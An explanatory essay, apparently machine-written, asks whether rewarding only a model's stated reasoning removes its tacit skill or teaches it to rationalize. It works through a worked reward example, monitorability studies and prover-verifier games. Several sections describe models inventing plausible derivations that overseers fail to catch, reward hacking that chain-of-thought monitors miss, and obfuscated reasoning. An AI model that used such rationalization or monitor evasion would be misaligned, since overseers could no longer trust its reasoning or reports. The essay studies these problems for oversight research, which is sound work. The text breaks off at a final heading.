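# Does supervising only stated reasoning select against tacit competence?

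## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Tacit competence is skill that a system reliably shows but does not, or cannot, explain in words that a reader could check. People have plenty of it, and so do artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers. This matters when someone trains a network by reading its explanations and rewarding the good ones, because a tacit skill comes without an explanation. Such training might remove the skill, or it might teach the network to invent reasons for answers that it reached another way.

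EchoNext, a neural network from Columbia University and the hospital group NewYork-Presbyterian, has a skill of this kind. It reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are cheap, routine recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and flags patients who may have structural heart disease, such as a faulty valve. Doctors normally need an ultrasound scan to find these conditions. According to NewYork-Presbyterian (2026), the network identified 77% of structural heart problems on 3,200 ECGs, compared with 64% for 13 cardiologists, and US regulators cleared it in June 2026. Pierre Elias, the physician who led its development, has read more than 10,000 ECGs. In Physics World's *Deep-learning model outperforms cardiologists in identifying hidden heart disease* (2025), Elias recalls learning at medical school that an ECG cannot reveal heart failure or valve disease, and admits being unable to "see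 what an AI model is seeing".

EchoNext gives a verdict on an ECG without reasons. A successor might be able to write, and its overseer might reward only written derivations in which every step names something a cardiologist can find on the trace and every inference is one a cardiologist would accept. The overseer would want this because, as the review *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* points out, doctors who cannot follow a model from trace to verdict cannot tell whether it relies on real physiology or on an artefact in the data, such as a quirk of one hospital's recording machine. But some of what the network does well may have no name in cardiology, and the successor could not include it in a derivation that met the overseer's standard.

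### How a model learns from a reward

The imagined successor is a language model, a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes by repeating that prediction, adding each new piece to its input, so what it writes early can affect what it writes later. The chain of thought is the text a language model writes before its final answer. On a hard problem, this text can hold intermediate results that the model uses later. It can also have no effect on the answer, if the network's answer was already determined by the question alone. A reader cannot easily tell from the text which of these happened.

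Stated reasoning, the wider term, covers any text that a model offers as its reasoning, whether working notes or a finished solution. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish among the raw chain of thought, the summary that a provider may release in its place, and an explanation written for the user. It matters which of these texts the overseer rewards, because each rewriting can remove hedges and changes of mind, or add a coherence that the original lacked.

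Predicting text does not by itself make a model good at diagnosis. Developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts at a task, a person or a program gives each attempt a number (the reward), and an algorithm changes the network so that better-rewarded attempts become more probable. One common scheme compares several attempts at the same problem. In its simplest form, the advantage of attempt *i* is its reward minus the group's average:

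*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *r̄*

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at reading one ECG, and the two correct ones earn 1 while the other six earn 0. The average is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. The algorithm raises the probability of all the text in the two correct attempts, including any reasoning that did not contribute to the correct answer. A reward selects against a skill when attempts that use the skill earn less than other attempts and so become rarer.

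### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

Under outcome supervision, the reward depends only on the final answer. In the hospital, somebody would wait for the ultrasound scan and compare it with the verdict. Under process supervision, the reward depends on the individual steps of the stated reasoning, so a cardiologist would mark the derivation line by line. Few hospitals could spare cardiologists to mark millions of derivations, so developers often train a process reward model, a second model that scores the steps of a solution. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the usual reason for scoring steps, which is that they show where a solution went wrong, while a judgement on the final answer alone is a single coarse signal for a long chain of thought.

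The idea is older than its use on chains of thought and was originally broader. In 2022 Ought, the organisation that began the research assistant Elicit, described a spectrum of whole systems. MuZero, a game-playing program, is at one end because its parts learn together to win and need not mean anything separately. Systems like the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and its deployment plan, are at the other end. Ought preferred systems like the telescope because many important tasks, such as forecasting over decades, produce outcomes too late to learn from, and because a capable system may learn to game whatever outcome measure it is given.

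Rewarding the steps in a model's written reasoning is a weaker intervention than building a system from parts that people understand. The overseer controls the written steps, but the network that produces them still consists of parameters that training has tuned as a whole. Ought conceded that neural networks in general are always partly outcome-based for this reason.

Step-by-step text does not imply process supervision. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model writes a chain of thought, then a verdict on each step of a solution, then a verdict on the solution's outcome, and the reward depends only on the last verdict. Many training schemes combine process and outcome supervision. The worry about tacit competence is strongest when only stated reasoning counts and a correct answer without a derivation gets no reward.

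### Polanyi's faces and Ryle's chess player

The term "tacit" comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose *Tacit Knowing* (1962) starts from the observation that we know some things we cannot tell. We recognise a familiar face at a glance, yet any description of it would fit millions of other people. To get around this, British police had witnesses pick the nearest eyes, lips and chin from a file of 550 facial features, but the composite picture was still only one clue among others. Similarly, medical students can read the symptoms of a disease in a textbook, but they still have to learn at the bedside what the disease looks like.

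Polanyi argues that when we attend to a whole, such as a face, we rely on its particulars without attending to them, so we cannot report them. We can turn our attention to the particulars and name some of them, but our performance may suffer, as when a player looks at the bat instead of the ball and misses the stroke. Polanyi also noticed that a cyclist can ride perfectly well with an entirely wrong idea of how cycling works. In one experiment that Polanyi cites, people came to anticipate an electric shock when they saw certain nonsense syllables, but named the wrong syllables when asked. Polanyi adds that once somebody had identified the right particulars, people could observe them readily enough, so some tacit knowledge does become explicit.

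The philosopher Gilbert Ryle described the opposite case, in which someone can state the rules but lacks the skill. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), he imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid one every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The stupid player memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but may still play badly because he does not see which maxim fits the position on the board. Another maxim about when to use the others would not help, because he would have to know how to apply that one too, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something does not reduce to knowing that certain things are true.

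Philosophers still argue about Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* recounts that Ryle's opponents take know-how to be knowledge of a truth, held in a special practical way, and that critics find this special way obscure. Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, objects that Ryle used the two phrases as technical tools against one particular doctrine and never meant to discover two types of knowledge. The question about training does not depend on who is right, only on the ordinary fact that it is possible to explain a task well or perform it well without doing both.

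The question also does not need the word "knowledge". *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) uses "tacit knowledge" in a technical sense that goes back to the philosopher Martin Davies, meaning an internal structure of a certain causal kind, and argues that language models can meet the conditions for it. "Competence" does not assume such a structure and requires only reliable performance and the absence of a checkable statement.

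### Three grades of tacit competence

*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that "cannot tell" could mean that we cannot say it at this moment, that we cannot say all of it at once, or that nobody ever could. The essay criticizes the sociologist Harry Collins, who grades tacit knowledge by how strongly it resists being made explicit. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* gives his categories as relational, somatic and collective, based on human relationships, bodies and societies. For a model in training, it is more useful to ask what text could exist and who could read it.

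Some skill is tacit only because nobody has put it into words yet. In the 1970s Collins visited laboratories that were copying a new design of laser. The scientists built in a short lead at the top, as in the working models, without necessarily knowing that the lead's inductance mattered. Someone could have explained this to them in one sentence. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) applies the same idea to organisations by having a language model read conversations with experts and write down some of the know-how that the experts' own accounts leave out.

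Other skills can be stated only at a length that no reader could check. A neural network on a digital computer is a finite list of arithmetical operations, so someone could print out EchoNext. The printout would state completely how the network gets from ECG trace to output, but no cardiologist could use it. Whether a statement is usable depends on the reader as well as on its length. Polanyi's formula for staying upright on a bicycle says that to correct a lean of angle *α* at speed *v*, the rider should steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to *v*²/*α*. No human can ride by following this formula, but Collins remarked that a robot with faster reactions might.

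The last grade is skill that cannot be stated at all. Polanyi came close to it with an experiment in which people learned to silence an unpleasant noise by twitching a muscle, so slightly that they could not feel themselves do it. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, goes much further. Expert systems, the rule-based programs of the 1980s, were meant to capture experts' knowledge in if-then rules, but they were far weaker than today's language models. Cheng infers that the models' advantage over those programs cannot be put into rules, and that the obstacle is structural, because the variables in a real skill all depend on one another continuously, while language and rules are discrete.

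Cheng's conclusion does not quite follow. The failure of the rule sets that people managed to write is little evidence about rule sets too long for anyone to write, and the printout of a network is a discrete description. In software, what supposedly cannot be stated may turn out to be statable but too long to read. Ryle would also have resisted the conclusion, because he held that one can always state the reasons for a skilled person's success "in principle, if not in practice".

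The two harder grades look alike to an overseer, because in neither case is there a text that the overseer could check and accept. Skill that simply hasn't been put into words yet is different, because an acceptable text exists and the model might find it. Nobody can tell the grade from performance alone. For example, given one photograph of a man's retina and one of a woman's, a neural network can tell which is which about 97 times in 100. According to *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, the features behind this remain elusive, even after researchers have tried heat maps and quantitative analysis. Everyone may have missed a one-line explanation, or no explanation may be shorter than the network itself.

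### Legible, faithful, monitorable

Suppose the writing successor to EchoNext produces this:

> The T waves point downward in the leads over the left side of the chest. This suggests a thickened heart wall. Refer the patient for ultrasound.

Suppose also that the T waves do point downward, but the network based its output on a faint pattern elsewhere and would have given the same output if they had pointed up.

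Legibility is how easily a given reader can follow stated reasoning and spot its errors. The text is legible to a cardiologist, who can check it in seconds. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) use a slightly narrower sense, whether the reader can follow the text at all, and they stress that legible reasoning may still be confused or uninformative. They separately score coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a reader would need to reach the same output. A complete argument in a language the reader does not know scores nothing for legibility but can get full marks for coverage.

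Faithfulness is how closely stated reasoning matches what produced the answer. The text here is not faithful, because it cites the T waves, which played no part in producing the answer. Li and colleagues set a demanding test for faithfulness, which requires that the network's internal activity represent the content of a reasoning step and that this representation help cause the output. Emmons and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure faithfulness directly yet, because nobody can fully interpret a network's internal computation as a process of reasoning.

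Monitorability is how well a reader of the chain of thought can predict a chosen property of the model's behaviour, so it depends on which property is chosen. The reader can easily tell whether this patient will get a referral, but learns nothing about whether the model will start making mistakes when the hospital buys new recording machines. Li and colleagues also require the reader, whom they call the monitor, to beat a baseline on new cases. The baseline is needed because, if the model sends 90% of patients home, a monitor that always guesses "home" is right 90% of the time without reading the text.

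### Five things that training might do

Say the successor starts out with EchoNext's tacit skill, and from then on only stated reasoning earns a reward.

The model may lose the skill, so that it stops using the unnamed pattern and diagnoses about as well as the textbook signs allow. A fall in accuracy is not enough to show this, because the model might have kept the skill but stopped using it when it has to write a derivation. Asking for only a verdict helps to distinguish the two cases. If accuracy recovers, the model still had the skill. If the pattern was a quirk of the recording machine, the overseer would want the model to lose it.

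The model may instead keep the skill behind a rationalization, which is stated reasoning composed to justify an answer reached another way, as in the T-wave text above. This is hard to detect because accuracy holds up and the derivations read well, so an overseer who checks only those two things sees a success. To detect it, the overseer has to alter the feature that the text cites, leave the rest of the trace unchanged, and see whether the verdict changes.

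In articulation, the result the overseer was hoping for, the model learns to state truthfully a skill that was tacit before. For example, it might name a small irregularity that cardiologists had overlooked. If a cardiologist who has only the text can then find the irregularity on new traces and diagnose better, the description teaches a real skill. The model itself may not work the same way, so the test by interference is needed here as well.

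The model may also use the skill without mentioning it. For example, it might write, "The rhythm is regular and the rate is normal. Refer the patient for ultrasound." Both observations are true, but neither supports the referral, and the model gives no false reason for it. A strict marker would give the unsupported referral no credit. A lax marker might accept it, and so might a reward that also gives credit for the final answer.

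Finally, developers may split the work between two models. A solver is trained to get the diagnosis right without explaining it, and an explainer is trained to write a case for the diagnosis that a reader can check. This could spare the solver the legibility tax, the accuracy lost when a model is trained to be checkable as well as correct. The explainer's text need not describe how the solver reached the diagnosis. For some purposes that doesn't matter, since a reader can verify a proof without knowing how anyone found it. But the text would not help an overseer find out whether the solver was relying on the recording machine.

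## Theory: what a reward for stated reasoning selects

Training on stated reasoning does not necessarily remove a model's tacit skill or teach the model to disguise it. The argument that it will do one or the other has three premises: some useful skill is tacit, the reward depends on the text the model writes, and training strengthens whatever earned reward. Each premise holds only in some training runs, and even where all three hold, the skill may survive undisguised.

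### The premises

Some useful skill, such as EchoNext's, is certainly tacit when training begins, but the argument depends on skill that stays tacit throughout training. A pattern that can be described in one line may not stay tacit, because the model may come across the description and earn reward for stating it.

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives a reason to expect harder cases. Networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts their parameters little by little to reduce their errors, while scientists learn by changing their picture of the world in ways they understand. ARC sees no reason why both processes should need the same effort to acquire the same knowledge. It compares a future version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, with a model that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The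 explaining model might well take much more training. ARC offers this as an intuition, and nobody has measured the difference.

Developers choose whether the reward depends on the text. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) warns that they may have to avoid strong optimization pressure on the chain of thought to keep it useful for catching misbehaviour. Developers who follow this advice grade only the result, so a tacit skill receives the same reward as a stated one. They may still want to grade other stated reasoning, such as finished solutions and explanations for users.

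The premise that training strengthens whatever earned reward is roughly true, but it also applies to computation that the text doesn't mention. When an attempt earns a high reward, the algorithm strengthens the internal computation that made the attempt likely. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained copies of three language models with rewards that contradicted the prompt. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the reward went to answers that exceeded it. In another, the model scored two chatbot answers that people had rated equally good, and earned the most reward by favouring the one from Google's Gemini. In the last task, which was programming, the model earned reward only for programs that passed some tests and failed others.

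Nobody graded the chains of thought. By the end of training, these copies did what the odd reward favoured in 87% of attempts on average, compared with 5% for control copies whose reward matched the prompt. Another language model monitored the chains of thought and flagged only 18% of those attempts. Some answers were three times longer than the limit, even though their chains of thought were mostly about how to stay within it.

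The same mechanism could strengthen a tacit skill even when reward depends only on the text. A model that recognises heart disease immediately can argue for that diagnosis from the start, so it attempts fewer derivations that fail. If that raises its text score, training will strengthen the recognition along with the writing.

### Penalty, no credit and no effect

Giving no credit to an unexplained verdict often has the same effect as penalising it when each attempt's reward is compared with the group's average. Yan and Hewitt also used this scheme.

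Suppose a correct verdict earns 0.5, an acceptable derivation earns another 0.5, and the model makes eight attempts at one ECG. Two attempts give the correct verdict with no derivation and earn 0.5 each. Four give the correct verdict with an acceptable derivation and earn 1 each. Two give an acceptable-looking derivation of the wrong verdict and earn 0.5 each. The average is 0.75, so the correct verdicts without a derivation have an advantage of −0.25 and become rarer, even though no one intended to penalise them.

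Now suppose that all eight attempts are bare verdicts, seven correct and one wrong. The average reward is about 0.44, so each correct verdict has an advantage of about 0.06 and becomes more common. A correct bare verdict earns the same reward as before, but it is now compared with different attempts. An explicit penalty for a missing derivation would make bare verdicts disappear faster from the mixed group, but it would have no effect when every attempt is a bare verdict, because it would lower each reward and the average by the same amount, leaving the advantages unchanged.

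If only the text earned reward, eight bare verdicts would all score 0, so every advantage would be 0 and the algorithm would learn nothing from the group. A reward also selects neither for nor against a skill if the grader sees only the text and the text would be the same without the skill. The grader then gives the same score whether or not the network has silently recognised the disease.

### A worked example

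A policy, in reinforcement learning, is a way of responding to inputs. Suppose that the successor to EchoNext could settle into any of four policies, and that the overseer uses this reward:

reward = (1 − *w*) × accuracy + *w* × text score

The weight *w* runs from 0, where only the verdict counts, to 1, where only the text counts.

Policy T recognises the disease and gives the diagnosis without reasoning. It is right 90% of the time and has a text score of 0. Policy V reasons in words from textbook signs to a diagnosis. It is right 75% of the time and has a text score of 1. Policy F recognises the disease as T does but invents a derivation. It is right 90% of the time and has a text score of 1 unless the overseer detects the invention, which happens with probability *d*. Policy A has learned to put the skill into words. It is right 88% of the time, because the words miss a little of what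 T picks up, and has a text score of 1.

| Policy | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.2 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T: recognises, gives no reasons | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0 |
| V: derives in words | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.875 | 1 |
| F: recognises, invents reasons | 0.90 | 0.92 − 0.2*d* | 0.95 − 0.5*d* | 1 − *d* |
| A: states the skill | 0.88 | 0.904 | 0.94 | 1 |

Leave A aside for a moment. At *w* = 0.5, F beats V only if *d* is below 0.15, so an overseer who catches one invention in five gets honest derivations and loses 15 points of accuracy. An overseer who catches one in ten gets inventions. In general, F beats V when

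(1 − *w*) × 0.15 > *w* × *d*

At *w* = 0.2, the overseer would have to catch more than 60% of inventions to make V the better policy. At *w* = 0.9, catching 2% would be enough. For a fixed *d*, putting more weight on the text discourages invention, because F's only advantage over V is accuracy, which then counts for less. T is never the best policy once the text has any weight and some inventions go undetected, because adding an invented derivation never lowers the reward and sometimes raises it.

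Policy A earns more than V at every weight below 1, and at *w* = 0.5 it earns more than F once *d* exceeds 0.02. If the overseer catches one invention in twenty at that weight, F earns 0.925, V earns 0.875 and A earns 0.94. The reward therefore selects articulation if A is available and rationalization if it isn't.

At *w* = 1, the reward doesn't directly depend on accuracy, so A and V tie, and nothing in the reward favors keeping the 13 points of accuracy that separate them. A model that wrote a flawless-looking case for a random verdict would score just as well, unless checking the derivation exposed wrong verdicts. In that case, accuracy would still affect the reward through the text score. Otherwise, the overseer would be rewarding only convincingness, which researchers have tried in training.

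### What the example leaves out

The table assumes that A is available, but reinforcement learning selects only among attempts the model makes. If one attempt in 10,000 states the unnamed pattern truthfully, only about one group of eight in 1,250 will contain such an attempt. Invented derivations in textbook language should be far more common, because the model was trained on so many textbook explanations. F could become dominant long before A began to spread, and A would then have only a small advantage in reward. With *d* at 0.1, A earns 0.94 and F earns 0.90.

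An overseer can make A easier to find. Yan and Hewitt showed a language model a selection of attempts with their rewards and asked it to guess what the reward favoured. They chose the guess that most helped an untrained model earn reward and added it to the prompt during training. The models then began to state what they were doing, with remarks such as "We need to produce buggy solution", and monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points on average, depending on the measure. The behaviour in these tasks can be described in one line, so the result is weak evidence about skills that would take pages to describe.

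The example also treats *d* as fixed. In training, inventions the overseer misses get more reward than those the overseer catches, so they become more common and *d* falls. An overseer who catches one invention in five at first may later catch only one in fifty, despite being just as careful.

Another omission is that one network produces both the text and the verdict, so training on one can change the other. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found two ways this happens when only outputs are rewarded. A model that learns to make its outputs look safe may generalize to making its chain of thought look safe too. And because later words depend on earlier ones, a safe-looking chain of thought can make a safe output more likely, so rewarding the output can also reinforce that chain of thought. The text may therefore change even when *w* = 0. The dependence of later words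 on earlier ones could also hurt F, because an invented derivation written before the verdict may lead the model to the wrong verdict.

The rewards also don't show whether a model that settles on V loses the tacit skill or just stops using it. Nothing rewards the model for recognising the unnamed pattern any more, so later training may overwrite the parameters behind that ability.

### Inaccessible information

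Invented explanations are hardest to catch when nobody knows the true one. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano called what the overseer is missing in such cases "inaccessible information". In *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, Alex Flint (2020) describes it as information that a model may learn quite accurately because it helps with prediction, but that people struggle to extract because they cannot construct the right reward.

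Flint imagines a world that has machine learning but not Newton's mechanics. People there successfully train a network to predict the positions of the planets. Then they want to know what moves the planets, so they reward the network for accurate predictions and also for a short, plausible description of what lies behind them. They can check the predictions against the sky, but they don't know the law of gravity, so they can't check the description against it. Their reward therefore trains the network to write descriptions that people find plausible.

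This is the reward from the worked example. Policy F is an example of what Christiano calls the instrumental policy, which gives whatever answer will score best. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a critical exposition of Christiano's ideas, adds that this policy may be simpler to learn than honest explanation because it deals only with things people can check. Training might then favor the simpler policy even when both earn the same reward.

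A commenter on Flint's piece doubted that the network would have discovered Newton's laws, since astronomers predicted the movements of the heavens for centuries without them. The objection matters for tacit competence generally. If the network works by something like a large table of past cycles, it has no law to state, and an overseer who insists on one is asking the network to make one up.

Flint concluded that people should rely less on search, in which an algorithm tries programs and keeps whichever score well, and more on design, which is how they build aeroplanes and microwave ovens. Christiano replied that search was working much better than design in AI, but hoped that AI systems might one day do the designing. Another commenter, who was working on a system with a hand-written learning algorithm, said the problem of inaccessible information was still very hard there. People may understand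 every part of such a system when it starts, but it can then read a book and learn things that nobody put in.

### Learning the prior

A month later, Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020) proposed a way to put what a network would learn from data into a form people can use. Beth Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* explains a simplified version with photographs of dogs, only some of which are labelled by breed. The human labellers know what dogs are but cannot tell the breeds apart. Every husky in the labelled photographs is on snow, but some in the unlabelled ones are on grass. A network trained in the usual way may learn that white pixels in the bottom half mean "husky", and fail to recognise the huskies on grass.

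Imitative generalization instead searches for a text, *Z*, that tells people how to label the photographs. The best *Z* is the one that maximises

log Prior(*Z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *Z*)

Here Prior(*Z*) is the probability a person assigns to the instructions *Z* being true before looking at the data. P(*y* | *x*, *Z*) is the probability a person assigns to the correct label *y* for photograph *x* if they take the instructions as true. The sum covers all the labelled photographs. Since people could not judge every candidate text, models learn to imitate both judgements. People then use the winning *Z* to label a random sample of the new photographs, and a network learns from those labels how to label the rest.

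Suppose that people give "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" a prior probability of 0.1 and the white-pixel rule 0.0001. If a reader using either text gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on every photograph, the texts fit the labels equally well, and the husky description scores higher by log 1,000, or about 6.9. But if the white-pixel rule lets the reader reach 0.95, it gains about 0.054 per photograph and overtakes the husky description at the 128th. Enough data can outweigh people's judgement of what is plausible. That is dangerous if the background predicts the labels better, but it would also allow an odd-sounding description of an unnamed ECG pattern to be selected even if cardiologists found it implausible.

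In the worked example, the overseer judges whether a derivation is acceptable, whereas this scheme scores the text by how well it helps a reader predict things they have not been told. An invented derivation that sounds right but doesn't help predict the next ECG would score badly, even if nobody noticed it was invented. The scheme therefore favours articulation, although *Z* need not describe how any existing network reaches its verdicts.

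Christiano's readers looked for ways unstated knowledge could get back in. Charlie Steiner suspected that the model imitating the human reader might store facts about the data, so that *Z* would not have to contain them. Christiano answered that this model learns only what a person would predict given *Z*. Nobody trains it on the true labels, so storing facts the person doesn't know would not improve its performance in training.

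Another commenter asked whether the last network, which imitates people's labels, brings the original problem back. Christiano replied that it only has to fill in answers between examples drawn at random from the same set, which neural networks do well. Daniel Kokotajlo objected that such a network could still give a catastrophic answer so rarely that training never revealed it. Christiano agreed that the scheme only guarantees good answers on average.

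### Whether the words can carry the skill

Barnes raises the objection most relevant to tacit competence. People who identify a dog's breed by looking for features described in words may do worse than people who have seen many dogs and recognise the breed without thinking. A text containing everything a vision model has learned about images would be extremely long. Diagrams would help with dogs, because people are good at seeing, but it is much less clear what would help them follow instructions about protein folding.

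Barnes suggests that *Z* could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts do. With only a text, a blind person would have to work through a photograph pixel by pixel, but they could easily use a network whose parts have labels such as "floppy ears" and "fluffy coat". The labels may be wrong, though, and a snow detector labelled "husky detector" would do just as well on the labelled photographs. Barnes hopes that people would give such a network a low prior when they saw the "husky detector" respond without any contribution from ears, tail or coat.

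Christiano's own view moved in this direction. In the original proposal, *Z* could be a library far too large for anyone to read. People would use it with the help of debate, in which two models argue before a human judge. By a later exchange in the comments, Christiano had moved away from this idea, partly because of the obfuscated arguments problem, in which even the debaters cannot find the flaw in a long argument. He now expected *Z* to be roughly as big as the network's parameters and to look a lot like them. For EchoNext, such a *Z* would be close to the printout that no cardiologist could use. *Notes on Learning the Prior* asks whether a *Z* like this reduces the proposal to interpretability, the attempt to understand trained networks by examining them.

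A large *Z* is also hard to judge as a whole. If it contains 1,000 independent statements and a reader is 99% sure of each, the probability that all of them are true is only about 1 in 23,000. In reality the statements depend on one another, and a person can examine only a few together. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show why examining a few at a time can fail. Suppose three claims say that the roll is "1 or 2", "1 or 3", and "1 or 4". Any two of them are true together with probability 1/4, and so are all three. If the last claim is changed to "2 or 3", any two are still true together with probability 1/4, but all three cannot be. A reader who checked only pairs could not tell the consistent set from the impossible one.

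ARC raised a further difficulty that would remain even if the search for *Z* worked perfectly. In its running example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and the owner wants to know whether the diamond is still there. The best model of the vault might have no part that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", so a person who adopted it could predict what the camera will show without being able to tell whether a robber has taken the diamond. Similarly, the best account of an ECG might not include valves or heart walls. ARC thought that people who examined such a model might find that their own concepts "click into place", but it wanted a procedure for recognising the right match and did not have one.

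*Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* questions how much ARC's argument about AlphaFold proves against methods such as debate. On the post's reading, the argument shows that explanations may take much more computing than predictions, and the owner of a valuable diamond could pay for that computing. The post concedes that the extra computing could matter a great deal between companies racing to build powerful AI. For policy A, the objection means that a skill left unarticulated after one training run may only need a larger computing budget to be put into words.

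In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested ways to steer models on tasks that people cannot supervise. None reliably handled all three difficulties built into the datasets. ARC has turned to methods that use a network's weights to estimate how often it will do something rare and unacceptable. These methods would not require the network to explain itself.

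## Theory: what a strong prover can show a weaker verifier

People can sometimes prove that they have a skill without describing it. Suppose Ann is colour-blind and holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her. Ben says that the colours differ. Out of Ben's sight, Ann tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the balls, then shows them to him again and asks whether she swapped them. Ben can see the colours, so he is right every time. If the balls were identical, he could only guess, and his chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. Ann is convinced after 20 correct answers, although Ben hasn't explained how he tells the balls apart.

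Their exchange is an interactive proof, an idea from 1980s computer science. A powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a statement is true, and the verifier does not have to trust the prover. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2025) gives the two standard conditions. Completeness means that if the statement is true, the honest prover gets the verifier to accept it with probability at least 1 − *ε*c. Soundness means that if the statement is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept it with probability above *ε*s. The error bounds *ε*c and *ε*s must add up to less than 1. In Ann's test, *ε*c is 0 and *ε*s is about one in a million.

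### The prover-verifier game

Somebody had to think of Ann's test. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, asked whether two neural networks could learn a test of their own by playing a game. The prover sees a yes-or-no problem *x* and sends one message *z*. The verifier sees both and estimates the probability of each answer. In training, each network tries to make its average loss small:

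verifier's loss = −log P(correct answer | *x*, *z*)

prover's loss = −log P("yes" | *x*, *z*)

The verifier therefore gains from being right, while the prover gains whenever the verifier answers "yes", so their interests conflict only when the true answer is no. In one task, the networks had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier learned to look there. If the image had no plus, the prover sent the coordinates of the most plus-like patch, and the verifier rejected it.

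Whether the game has such a result depends on which network commits to a strategy first. If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt to it and exploit any information in its messages. That would hurt the prover whenever the true answer is no, so it does best by sending messages that reveal nothing. Anil and colleagues call this "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda technique of spreading so much rubbish that nobody can tell what is true.

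If the verifier commits to a test first, the prover will exploit any weakness in it. A verifier that anticipates this does best to choose a test that nobody can fool, and the prover can then do no better than to send real proofs where they exist. This outcome is a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader chooses its strategy expecting the follower to reply as well as it can. Anil and colleagues proved that, if the verifier has a complete and sound test available, these equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols.

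The proof also requires that the verifier commit before it sees the problem. Otherwise it could commit to the right answer to that one problem and ignore the prover. When both networks commit at the same time, good protocols are still equilibria, but so are some bad ones. For example, the verifier may ignore all messages, in which case the prover gains nothing by sending useful ones.

An overseer who publishes a marking scheme and then trains a model against it has also moved first. But the theorem helps only if the overseer chose the scheme by working out how the model would exploit it.

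### Completeness and soundness for written solutions

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, adapted the game to school mathematics, where the verifier reads a written solution. Let correct(*x*, *z*) be 1 if the final answer of solution *z* to problem *x* is right, and 0 otherwise. The verifier's score *v*(*x*, *z*) lies between 0 and 1. A prover *π* is checkable by *v* when two conditions hold:

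- Completeness: for every *x*, correct(*x*, *π*(*x*)) = 1 and *v*(*x*, *π*(*x*)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every prover *π*′ in the same family and every *x*, if correct(*x*, *π*′(*x*)) = 0, then *v*(*x*, *π*′(*x*)) = 0.

Provers are in the same family if, for example, they have the same size and architecture. The restriction to one family reflects the practical question of whether one system can rely on another of a known kind.

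In their game, the prover is assigned to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky prover should write incorrect solutions that convince it. The prover gets more reward for any solution that fits its role than for any that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, it gets more reward for those the verifier scores higher. The verifier is penalized for misjudging solutions from either role.

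Their Theorem 1 states that a verifier-leading equilibrium exists exactly when completeness and soundness hold. It is easy to show that these two properties are sufficient. When both hold, the helpful prover already writes correct solutions with the top score, the sneaky prover can't get the verifier to accept an incorrect solution, and the verifier makes no mistakes, so none of them can gain by changing strategy.

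For the other direction, suppose the players are in equilibrium and the verifier's loss is 0. If the helpful prover answered some problem incorrectly, it could earn more by switching to a correct solution. If the verifier gave one of the helpful prover's correct solutions less than full marks, its loss would be above 0. And if any incorrect solution could score above 0, the sneaky prover would switch to it. All three cases contradict the assumption, so both properties hold.

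Most of the difficulty is in getting the verifier's loss to 0, which the theorem assumes. Kirchner and colleagues take this assumption for granted. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proves its own theorem in a similar way and justifies the assumption by noting that the verifier could be a perfect classifier. But a perfect classifier recognises every correct answer, so it hardly needs to read the reasoning. The proof would also work with the weaker assumption of Anil and colleagues, that the verifier has some complete and sound test available. If it has no such test, its loss in equilibrium is above 0 and the theorem guarantees nothing.

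Real models also break other assumptions. The theorem allows a prover to be any fixed rule that assigns a solution to each problem, whereas a language model samples its text at random and can represent only some of these rules. Training neural networks may also fail to find an equilibrium. Kirchner and colleagues therefore looked for approximate versions of the two properties in their experiments, such as a verifier that resists a limited set of attacks. *Trust but Verify* (2026) adds that a language model near the limit of its competence in a subject may reject good arguments, which breaks completeness, or miss the flaws in bad ones, which breaks soundness.

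### Letting the verifier ask questions

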